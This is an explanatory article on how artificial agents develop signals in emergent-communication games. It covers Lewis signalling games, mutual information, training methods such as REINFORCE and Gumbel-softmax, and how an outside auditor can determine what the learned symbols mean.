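# Symbol grounding in agent communication: how to check what learned signals mean

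## Senders, receivers and where word meanings are stored

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research in which artificial agents get a shared task and a channel for messages, but no vocabulary. Training rewards the agents when they succeed together, and over many rounds the symbols they exchange come to stand for things such as a colour, an object in a picture or the direction in which a ball rolled. The agent that produces a message is the sender, the agent that acts on it is the receiver, and the thing a signal stands for is its referent. Most of these agents are now neural networks. Each stores a private lexicon, a record of which signal goes with which referent, in its network weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agents can use their lexicons, but people cannot read them directly, so an outsider needs an audit to find out what the signals mean or whether a message carries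 the information it appears to carry.

### The symbol grounding problem

The question of how symbols get their meaning is older than neural agents. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised it against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which manipulates tokens based only on their shapes. His example is learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words and never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought this would be difficult for an adult learning a second language, though cryptologists manage something like it by using their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought a first-language learner could not do it at all, and a system that contains only symbols is in the same position.

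Harnad's proposed solution was to build names from the bottom up. A learner acquires a detector that picks out horses from sensory input, and attaches the name "horse" to it. The learner does the same for "stripes". The name "zebra" can then be defined purely by description, as a horse with stripes. It is connected to the world through the names "horse" and "stripes", so a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the detectors.

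A neural sender that takes pictures as input and emits symbols therefore has what Harnad's symbol system lacked, a causal path from object to name. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise reads the 1990 argument as aimed only at symbolic AI. Harnad added in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, since an automated dictionary can work without its symbols meaning anything to it. An audit can therefore set aside whether the symbols mean anything to the sender. The auditor's task resembles the easier of Harnad's two cases, because the auditor already has a language and experience of the world, and must work out what the sender's symbols refer to in that world.

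### Lewis's signalling game

In the 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis gave an account of meaning that suits this task because it starts from behaviour. Lepore and Stone retell the standard example, from Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming. Revere must place the defences but can see only the church tower. One lantern means they are coming by land, and two mean by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as the sexton and Revere both used it.

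Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, sets out the general game. One of N states occurs. The sender sees the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act fits each state, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not. A sender's strategy is a rule from states to signals, and a receiver's is a rule from signals to acts. Lewis called a pair of rules that succeeds in every state a signalling system. With three states there are six such systems, one for each way of assigning three signals to three states, and all six give the same score. If the sender and receiver both swap the same two signals (a relabelling), their score does not change. An outsider therefore cannot tell which of the six systems is in use from the shape of the signals or the pair's success.

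Meaning here is a convention in Lewis's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents his analysis, a convention solves a recurring coordination problem. Nobody gains by departing from it alone, and another solution would have worked if everyone had adopted it.

Agents can also settle on something worse than a signalling system. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for two states, and the receiver responds as well as it can without knowing which of the two holds. Skyrms reports that once there are three states, simulated evolution ends in partial pooling often enough to matter, so an auditor can't safely assume that each referent has its own signal.

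Lewis's account also makes meaning very coarse, as Lepore and Stone observe. One lantern means "the British are coming by land" just as much as "prepare the land defences", and nothing in the game distinguishes the report from the order. This limit also applies to any dictionary an auditor might write.

A referential game is Lewis's game in which the receiver's only act is to identify what the sender saw. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe an influential version from 2017. The sender network receives two photographs, say of a dog and a car, drawn from about 500 categories, with one marked as the target. It emits a single symbol. The receiver network gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. If it picks the target, both networks receive a reward. The symbols have no preassigned meanings.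 Lazaridou and Baroni warn that the agents might win by naming the categories, as people would, but might also win with as few as two symbols by comparing the brightness of patches in the two pictures.

This is a discrimination game, because the receiver chooses from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the target from the message alone. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the score in a reconstruction game involves no object except the target, so it does not measure whether the same message would also have fitted a different object. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) places the two games at opposite ends of a spectrum, where discrimination becomes reconstruction as the list of candidates grows.

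### A lexicon in a table, a lexicon in weights

Before deep learning, experimenters could simply open an agent's lexicon and read it. Luc Steels, a pioneer of such experiments in the 1990s, built agents that kept an explicit list of words, meanings and scores. In the experiments that Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, describe, two Sony robot dogs watch a person push a ball, and one then describes the event to the other. The agents begin with no words and no categories. Each agent divides its sensory channels into categories, invents words by combining random syllables, and moves a word's score up or down by 0.05 after a game. After 4,412 games the lexicon of one agent had sixteen rows, among them these:

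| Word | Meaning in the agent's store | Researchers' gloss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| livego | category-1: angle of movement, upper half of the range | moves leftward | 1.00 |
| votozu | own-perspective | from the speaker's point of view | 0.95 |
| fupowi | category-4: sideways end position, lower half of the range | ends right | 0.50 |

The agent's table was private, since its partners received only the words, but the experimenters could print it and see differences in meaning that the success rate hid. In one logged game, the speaker used "ganagu" to mean that the ball ended on the right, and the hearer took it to mean that the ball moved rightward. The game counted as a success because the ball had done both. English glosses can also hide differences. The same agent had two words, "suvuko" and "patide", for two categories that the researchers both glossed as "moves rightward", although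 one category measured the angle of the ball's path and the other measured its change in sideways position.

Neural agents have no such list. A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights store what the network has learned, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position while the network processes a particular input. Activations change with the input, so they show what the network is doing with a given picture or message.

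The Brussels laboratory where Steels once worked now trains agents of this neural kind, which makes for a neat comparison. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, give each agent two small networks. One turns an object into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a word into a vector of the same length. The agent measures how well a word suits an object by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up, with a scaling factor. Call the result sim(object, word). As a sender, the agent scores each word w for its target t by

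δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − max sim(j, w), taken over the other objects j in the scene,

using a smooth approximation of the maximum, and it favours words with a high score. As a receiver, it picks the object most similar to the word it got. These two networks hold everything the agent has learned, and they serve for perceiving, speaking and understanding alike.

The closest equivalent to a dictionary row in this design is the list of numbers that represents each word at the input to its network. On its own, that list is no more readable than a row of Harnad's Chinese dictionary. It must pass through two more layers and be compared with an encoded object before any association appears. Somebody with the weights could compute sim for any word and any picture, but only one pair at a time, and the possible pictures are endless. Even a complete list of similarities would not determine what the agent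 will send, because δ depends on the other objects shown with the target, so a car next to a dog may get a different word from the same car next to a bus.

One response is to restore an explicit table of word meanings. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes a symbolic record on the listener's side, which a neural system could use to make explicit what it otherwise represents internally. For agents without such a record, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the interpretation of their languages as a notable gap in the research.

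A language model is a large network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. It becomes an agent when software lets it send messages, use tools and read the results. Its messages usually consist of ordinary words, which seem to have public meanings, although some systems pass internal vectors instead. Researchers now have such models play referential games too. In the 2026 work on frozen models, the prompts change but the weights do not, so any new convention between the players must be stored in text. An auditor could, in principle, read that text, but the players may not use it in its public sense.

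### Measuring the tie between signal and object

Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about an object. For objects o and signals s,

I(O; S) = Σ p(o, s) · log₂ [ p(o, s) / (p(o) · p(s)) ],

where p(o, s) is the share of rounds in which o and s occur together, p(o) and p(s) are the shares in which each occurs at all, and the sum runs over every pair. The fraction compares how often the pair turns up with how often it would turn up by chance. Suppose a sender sees a car in 50 rounds and a dog in 50, and can send signal A or signal B. Three possible codes give three 2×2 tables of counts:

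| | Perfect: A | Perfect: B | Noisy: A | Noisy: B | Useless: A | Useless: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Dog | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

In the perfect code, each of the two filled cells contributes 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 and the empty cells contribute nothing, so the total is 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. In the noisy code, each large cell contributes 0.45 · log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.382 and each small one 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −0.116, for a total of about 0.53 bits. An error in one round out of ten therefore removes nearly half the information. In the useless code, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. Partial pooling falls in between. With three equally likely states, two of which share a signal, the signals carry about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58.

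If we swap the columns of the perfect code, so that A goes with the dog, the mutual information is still 1 bit, because relabelling doesn't change it. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) makes the general point that mutual information measures how many bits get through, but not which bits or what they mean. The meanings are in the codebook. Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008), in *The transmission sense of information*, note that Shannon's theory leaves out semantics on purpose.

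Skyrms proposed a finer measure that keeps some of the detail lost in the total. As Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) describe it in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the measure records, for each state separately, the logarithm of the factor by which a signal changes that state's probability. In the noisy code, signal A raises the probability of a car from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives +0.85, and lowers that of a dog from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives −2.32. Averaging these values over the rounds gives the same 0.53 bits, but the separate values show which object A makes more likely. They still describe only the sender. Shea and colleagues note that this kind of content would be unchanged if the receiver chose the worst possible act for every signal.

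### What an auditor has to work with

An auditor needs to know what the sender saw to fill in even a 2×2 table of signals and objects. Often the only evidence is a log of messages, which shows how often and in what order signals were sent, but not what the sender saw. If the inputs were also saved, the auditor can fill in the table and propose a meaning for each signal. With access to the weights, the auditor can also rerun the agents on chosen inputs, swap one message for another, and record activations. Denamganaï's experiments on the oversight of language models test the same differences in access by comparing monitors that read an activation, a text describing it, or the transcript of the conversation.

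Lazaridou and Baroni liken the work to linguistic fieldwork among aliens. The auditor does not know in advance where one "word" ends and the next begins, and cannot assume that a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts. A finished entry such as "A stands for the car" means that the sender network produces A when the car is the target, and that the receiver network takes the right action for the car when it gets A.

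## How training attaches a signal to a referent

Before training, neither network links a symbol such as "A" to an object such as the car. Both start with random weights, so the sender's symbol is almost unrelated to its input, and the receiver's action is almost unrelated to the symbol. Training builds both relationships together, using little more than a record of which rounds succeeded.

### One round of training

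In most referential games, a round begins when the sender network takes in the target as a list of numbers and computes a score for each symbol in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program then draws one symbol at random with those probabilities. The receiver network takes in the symbol, along with any candidates, and selects an act in much the same way. If the act fits the target, both agents get a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. An update rule then changes the weights of both networks slightly to make the choices from a successful round more likely. If the sender always sent its highest-scoring symbol instead of drawing at random, training would never test whether another symbol worked better.

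*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the simplest version with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for every signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the state it sees and sends the matching signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball from the matching urn to choose its act. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. A pairing that worked once, perhaps by luck, therefore becomes slightly more likely.

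A neural network uses the same weights for every input, rather than a separate urn for each object, so an update after one picture of a dog also changes what the sender does with other dogs and with anything else the network represents in a similar way. Toquebiau and colleagues work out the effect of an update for their agents, which choose words by similarity. After a success, the sender's update raises the similarity between the word it used and the target, and lowers the similarity between that word and the other objects in the scene. After a failure, the sender's weights don't change, and only the receiver learns, because the experiment then shows it the right object.

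### Learning through a discrete choice

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final score to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have changed that score. This requires every step from the weights to the score to be smooth. Sampling a symbol isn't smooth, because a tiny change in a symbol's probability usually leaves the sampled symbol unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different one. Researchers usually get around this in one of two ways.

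The first is REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It uses only the reward and the sender's own probabilities:

change in the sender's weights ∝ R · ∇ log π(s | o),

where π(s | o) is the probability that the sender gave to symbol s for object o, R is the reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the quantity after it fastest. If R is 1, the symbol becomes more likely for that object. A single update can mislead, since the receiver may have guessed correctly, but the average over many rounds points towards a higher success rate.

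The drawback is noise. *EGG*, a software toolkit for these experiments (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), describes the standard remedy, which is to subtract a running average of past results from each new result. If a pair wins 70% of its rounds, a win then counts as +0.3 and a loss as −0.7, so the sender also learns from losses. Experimenters often give the sender a small bonus for varying its choices. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that a small bonus was crucial for successful training, while a large one prevented communication.

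The second method, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, replaces the single symbol with a mixture during training. For each symbol i with probability pᵢ, the program draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and computes

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the mixture is to a single symbol. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.1, the message is about 60% symbol 1 and 40% symbol 2 at τ = 1, but 98% symbol 1 at τ = 0.1. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, the path from the sender's weights to the receiver's answer is smooth and ordinary backpropagation works. The gradient measures how the answer would have changed if the mixture had been slightly different, which gives the sender more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

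Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, compared the two methods in a game where the receiver had to find one photograph among 128. They warned that a mixture can carry much more information than a symbol. When they trained on mixtures and then tested with discrete symbols, success fell by up to 20%. To fix this, they used the straight-through version, in which the receiver gets only the strongest symbol but the backward calculation treats the message as the mixture. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as this method, although it did better when messages were one symbol long. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) still trains on mixtures and switches to discrete symbols for evaluation. An auditor of such a system should check whether the receiver was trained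 on mixtures or discrete symbols, since the logged symbols may differ from the messages it received in training.

### Two objects and two symbols

The smallest possible game shows how a code can start from almost nothing. Objects A and B are equally likely, and the sender has symbols 1 and 2. Let x be the probability that it sends 1 for A, and y the probability that it sends 1 for B. Let u be the probability that the receiver chooses A after symbol 1, and v the probability that it chooses A after symbol 2. The success rate is

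½ [xu + (1−x)v + y(1−u) + (1−y)(1−v)],

where the first two terms cover rounds with A and the last two cover rounds with B. Multiplying out gives a shorter form:

½ [1 + (x−y)(u−v)].

The difference x−y measures how much the symbol depends on the object, and u−v measures how much the receiver's choice depends on the symbol. If either difference is zero, the sender and receiver do no better than guessing.

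The slope of the success rate in u, meaning how fast success rises as u rises, is (x−y)/2. The slope in x is (u−v)/2. The slopes in v and y are the same with the sign reversed. Suppose that random starting weights give the sender an accidental lean, x = 0.55 and y = 0.45, while the receiver ignores the symbols, so that u and v are both 0.5. The sender has nothing to gain from changing yet, because its slope is zero. The receiver's slope is 0.05, so training pushes u up and v down. Once u is larger than v, the sender's slope is positive too, and x rises, which makes the receiver's slope steeper. If every step moves each probability by a tenth of its slope, the lean grows like this:

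| Step | x | y | u | v | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The success rate barely changes for twenty steps and then rises to 100% in the next twelve, although the lean grows throughout. If the sender had started with x = 0.45 and y = 0.55, every number would have been mirrored, and the pair would have ended up using symbol 1 for B with the same perfect score. If the two agents start with opposite leans, the larger lean determines which symbol goes with which referent.

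REINFORCE follows the same slope without knowing u or v. Let the sender's weights produce a score z for object A, with x = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ). When A comes up and the sender sends symbol 1, the rule changes z in proportion to R(1−x). When it sends symbol 2, the change is proportional to −Rx. The rewards average u and v in the two cases, so the average change is

x·u·(1−x) − (1−x)·v·x = x(1−x)(u−v),

which always has the same sign as the slope in x. The factor x(1−x) shrinks as x nears 0 or 1, so a real sender approaches certainty without quite reaching it.

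### Equally good codes, and codes that get stuck

Lewis's three-state game has six equally good codes, and a game with ten symbols and ten referents has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reports Skyrms's view that meaning emerges when the players break this symmetry and settle on one code. In practice, the random start and chance events in the early rounds largely determine which code that is. If someone retrains the same networks from a new random start, an auditor will probably need a new dictionary.

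Agents can also get stuck in partial pooling. Suppose a sender with three states uses signal 1 for both the first and second states, and signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for the third. The pair succeeds two-thirds of the time. If the sender tries signal 3 for the second state, it fails because the receiver takes signal 3 to mean the third state. If the receiver tries the second act after signal 3, it also fails, because the sender only sends signal 3 in the third state.

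Hu and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that urn learners always reach a one-to-one code in the two-state game, and prove that in larger games the learners can end up in arrangements like this one. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports simulations of simple reinforcement in which about 9% of runs failed to reach an optimal code with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* adds that sharing becomes more likely when some states are more common than others, as they would be in most real data.

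The learning rule also affects how informative the code becomes. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proves that a rule based on a sequence of yes-or-no decisions always reaches an optimal code when there are as many signals as states. By contrast, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the payoff of each choice, end up with a code that is highly but not fully informative, even when their interests coincide.

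### The photograph game of 2017

The game with the dog and the car comes from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), which appeared at a 2017 conference. The game used 463 everyday concepts in 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons, with 100 photographs of each concept. The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers from a vision network already trained to recognise objects, not as raw pixels. The agents learned through REINFORCE.

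Every version of the pair won at least 99% of its test games, but the codes differed greatly. An "informed" sender, designed to compare the two images feature by feature, used 58 or 38 of the 100 available symbols, depending on which layer of the vision network supplied the images. An "agnostic" sender without this design used two, which seemed to mean roughly "living" and "non-living".

To see whether the symbols matched human concepts, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for them, and measured purity, the share of objects that belonged to the commonest category in their group. They compared this with the purity of shuffled groups. In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, for example a Chihuahua for one and a Boston terrier for the other. The idea was to stop the agents from relying on details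 of one picture. For the layer used in both versions, the results were:

| Sender and vocabulary size | Symbols used, same → different photographs | Purity (%) | Purity above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | 38 → 43 | 41 → 45 | 23 → 21 |
| Informed, 10 | 10 → 10 | 32 → 37 | 17 → 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | 2 → 2 | 19 → 23 | 15 → 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | 2 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 15 → 12 |

The paper reports the small rise in purity as the expected effect of the change, but after correction for chance, purity fell in three of the four cases. The paper also concludes that the symbols "capture general conceptual properties of the objects" and not low-level visual ones. Purity was above chance throughout, which supports a link with categories. However, more than half of the objects did not fit their group's main category, and the vision network had already supplied much of the conceptual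 structure. Later researchers tested the claim more rigorously with images of pure noise.

In a further experiment, the sender spent half its training naming photographs with 100 ordinary English labels, which made training favor one code over the millions of others. When a target had one of those labels, the sender used that label 47% of the time, against 1% by chance. The researchers then trained a sender in the same way on a game with other photographs, most of which showed nothing the labels named. People asked to choose between two pictures from the sender's word were right 68% of the time. The sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people understood it, although a dictionary entry translating the signal as "dolphin" would have been wrong.

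### Which features get a signal

Training rewards only the distinctions that help the receiver choose. Denamganaï explains that messages can stay coarse when the distractors (the wrong candidates) are random, but must include a specific detail when the distractors differ from the target only in that detail. Whether the agents see the same image also matters. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) lists this and how the distractors are chosen among the design decisions that distinguish referential games.

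*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) showed how sensitive the code is to the way the game is set up. The agents learned from raw images of single coloured shapes. With 19 distractors, the sender used 1,068 messages, whose beginnings and ends gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. With one distractor, it used 13 messages that matched no obvious property. When the two agents saw the object in different places, position was no longer useful, and the sender used eight messages that mainly described colour. When the researchers also balanced the numbers of colours and shapes, it used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour and ignored shape. The agents' success rate stayed between 86% and 94% throughout.

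In the same study, agents that received lists of attributes used the same message for many concepts. With messages of at most two symbols, the sender used 31 messages for 363 concepts, about 11 concepts each, and the pair still succeeded 92% of the time. The four random distractors seldom included another concept with the same message, so the agents had little pressure to distinguish those concepts. Allowing ten symbols raised the number of messages to 355. When the distractors were instead things that appear together in real scenes, such as sheep and cows with a goat, the concepts that shared a message were much less alike, because the agents had to tell apart similar things that occur together. An auditor who expects an ambiguous message to cover a family of similar objects could therefore be badly wrong.

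The statistics of the objects matter even when the distractors are random. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) used objects with five features, each with four equally likely values. The sender had enough symbols to name all of the roughly 1,000 possible objects but used only about 50. In each run, the symbols carried more information about three of the features than about the other two, and which three was arbitrary. Three features were probably enough because a random distractor matches the target on any given three only about once in 64 rounds. The receiver can still guess in those rounds, so a code for three features would succeed about 99% of the time, close to the agents' actual rate of 98.6%.

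The researchers then made one feature lopsided, so that it took the same value in 75% of objects. Two random objects differed in that feature 41% of the time, compared with 75% for each of the others. The sender almost stopped describing it. Mutual information between that feature and the messages averaged 0.07 bits out of a possible 1.15, while the other four rose from about 0.6 bits to about 0.8. The symbols also do not seem to have simply named individual feature values. In the balanced version, the five features, taken one at a time, account for about 3 of the nearly 5.5 bits of entropy in the messages. If the sender always used the same symbol for the same object, the rest of the information was about combinations of features.

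Toquebiau and colleagues found such combinations in their 2026 experiments with photographs of celebrities. One symbol went with smiling, young and blond-haired faces, and another with grey-haired men who were not young. Human annotators had labelled these features, but the agents never saw the labels, so the symbols may also track things that nobody labelled, such as lighting or head angle.

### Grounding in richer environments

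Recent experiments extend what a signal can stand for. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), two agents whose different bodies give them different internal sensations converge on a shared vocabulary for emotions. Unlike objects in a photograph, emotions have no stable appearance for the agents to point at.

In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents forage on a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the squares next to it. Each agent can learn the score of only one of two items, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent can send one of four messages. In a second game, they must collect the items in the order they appeared, so a useful message has to refer to something in the past. Each agent learns separately, using a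 more stable algorithm related to REINFORCE. It looks up incoming messages in its own table, which holds a list of 16 numbers for each of the four messages, and training adjusts those numbers.

Simple classifiers could recover the items' positions, scores and times of appearance from message sequences with better-than-chance accuracy. This doesn't prove that the partner used the information, but when both items had high scores, agents that could send messages succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for agents trained without being able to send messages or see each other.

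The most useful result for an auditor is that an agent can learn to send one code and understand another. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of games together, but an agent playing with its own copy succeeded in just 6.5%. The success rate with a copy rose to 96.8% when agents sometimes played with their own copies in training, and to 94.4% when they trained in a group of three. A private lexicon can therefore need two entries for the same symbol, one for when the agent sends it and one for when it receives it.

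Larger groups don't necessarily remove the problem. When Toquebiau and colleagues split a group of ten into five permanent senders and five permanent receivers, the group still reached 95% success on the celebrity photographs. But two senders describing the same target in the same scene chose the same word only 16% of the time, compared with 74% in groups whose members took both roles. The receivers had learned each sender's code separately, so an auditor would need a dictionary for each sender.

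## Deciding what counts as recovering a meaning

Whether an auditor writes one dictionary for a whole group or one for each sender, every entry is a claim that could be wrong. "A means ripe" might be a claim about the pictures that trigger A, what the receiver does when it gets A, or how people would read A. An entry can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so the auditor has to decide which one the entries should describe before looking for them.

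### What an entry could claim

Take an invented fruit-sorting line. A sender network sees each piece of fruit and emits a signal, and a receiver network puts the fruit in a crate for today's market or in storage. In the log, the sender used A for ripe tomatoes and ripe strawberries, B for unripe ones and C for bruised ones. The receiver chose the market crate after A or C, and storage after B. The auditor could write at least four kinds of entry for A:

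| What the entry describes | Entry for A | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that trigger A | The logged pictures of ripe tomatoes and ripe strawberries | It makes no prediction about a new picture |
| A property those inputs share | "Red", or "ripe" | The log fits both, and only something like a tomato that stays green when ripe would separate them |
| What the receiver does | "Put in the market crate" | A and C become synonyms, although the sender uses them for different fruit |
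| How people read A | "Red", if most people say so when they see the pictures | People can agree with one another and still be wrong about the next tomato |

A list of triggers also can't show when a signal is wrong. If a red but unripe apple triggered A, it would just be added to the list. Shea and colleagues argue that people who discuss signalling models already rely on a richer idea of content than statistical information, especially where false content matters. They define a signal's functional content by the degree to which a state of the world helps to stabilise the way the sender and receiver use the signal. If the two networks are rewarded for sending ripe fruit to market, ripeness keeps A in use, and A is false of the unripe apple. But if the sender network responds to colour, "red" will predict its next signal better than "ripe" will. An auditor who wants to know what a signal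 is for may therefore write a different entry from one who wants to know when it will appear.

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives an example in which a translator must choose between a true message and a useful one. There are three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape that also has many sides, and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "many" and "few". The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the target. Translating "hexagon" by what it stands for gives "many", which is true, but the listener won't know which lever to pull because one many-sided shape is large and the other is small. A translation chosen for its effect on the listener would be "few", which gets the listener to pull the right lever even though it is false.

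Andreas and colleagues chose the true translation because they wanted people to form correct beliefs about the system. On their criterion, two messages match if they lead a listener to the same probabilities for what the speaker is seeing. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They prove that if the divergence is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a divergence of 0.005, the listener loses at most 0.1. For "hexagon" and "many", however, D is about 0.69, and the bound of about 1.18 is uninformative because the listener can't lose more than 1. A translation chosen for its meaning therefore also preserves behaviour, but only if the second language has a close enough word.

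A practical target for an audit is a recoverable meaning, one that an outsider can state and that correctly predicts how the agents use the signal, including in new cases. The auditor must be able to write it as an entry, either in words or as a rule that a program can apply to new inputs. The entry must predict when the sender will and won't use the signal, and what the receiver will do with it. In the fruit example, that may take two clauses, such as "the sender uses A for red fruit, and the receiver responds by choosing the market crate". The auditor should test these predictions on inputs set aside before writing the entry, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple guess, such as always predicting the sender's most common signal.

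This standard doesn't require human agreement. People's readings are a good source of hypotheses, but the ten people who understood "dolphin" as a stretch of sea in the 2017 photograph game were using their own knowledge to correct for a misleading label. A full technical description isn't enough either. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* distinguishes a protocol, which is how agents encode, transmit and decode messages, from a language, which is the vocabulary they use to convey meaning. An auditor could describe every weight involved in the protocol without producing a usable entry.

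### Rival translations of the same behaviour

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that behaviour always fits more than one translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument. A translator with no knowledge of the local language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and guesses that the word means "rabbit". The speaker agrees when the translator tries the word on other rabbits, and disagrees when the translator tries it on an owl. These answers fit "rabbit", but they fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts.

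Quine argued that the translator cannot settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear and foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the translator must first have translated "is the same as". If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the rival translation too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to turn tests like this into a stronger objection to Quine. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a sufficiently odd translation of the other words can always accommodate the new evidence.

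Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct, a stronger claim than that translators lack evidence. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even all the physical facts would not determine which translation is correct. An auditor who has a neural agent's weights and inputs has nearly all the physical facts about it. If Quine is right, that access will improve the auditor's predictions but never give the auditor a reason to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part" as a translation.

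An auditor can accept this result because the two translations predict the same signals and the same acts. By the standard of recoverable meaning, they are two wordings of one entry, much as "the British are coming by land" and "prepare the land defences" were for Lewis's lantern. Quine himself thought translation was possible in practice.

"Red" and "ripe" are more ordinary rivals, because some fruit is one but not the other. A new test case can rule out any entry that makes a wrong prediction about an input the auditor can produce. But it can't rule out all the rivals at once, as Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" illustrates. Suppose that "green" applies to green things until some time *t* and to blue things afterwards. Every observation before *t* fits this rule as well as the usual one, and *t* could be any date. A network could follow a similar rule, using A for ripe fruit in pictures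 from the packing shed and for red fruit in pictures from anywhere else. Testing with pictures from a farm shop would expose that rule, but not one whose boundary lies somewhere the auditor never looked. Each entry should therefore come with the range of inputs on which the auditor tested it.

When several interpretations fit the evidence, people usually pick the least strange one. David Lewis defended a version of this rule, in which a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use, so "green" means green and not grue. Quine's translator has a practical reason to prefer "rabbit", since the speaker is also a person and presumably thinks in terms of rabbits and trees too. That reason is weaker for a neural network, which lacks a person's senses and needs. A rule that seems bizarre to the auditor may be the easiest for the network to learn.

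### Do inputs with the same message resemble each other?

An auditor can test part of this before writing any entries. If a code has fewer messages than there are possible inputs, some messages must cover several inputs, and the auditor can check whether those inputs are alike. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, call a code semantically consistent if

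average over messages *m* of Var(X | *m*) < Var(X).

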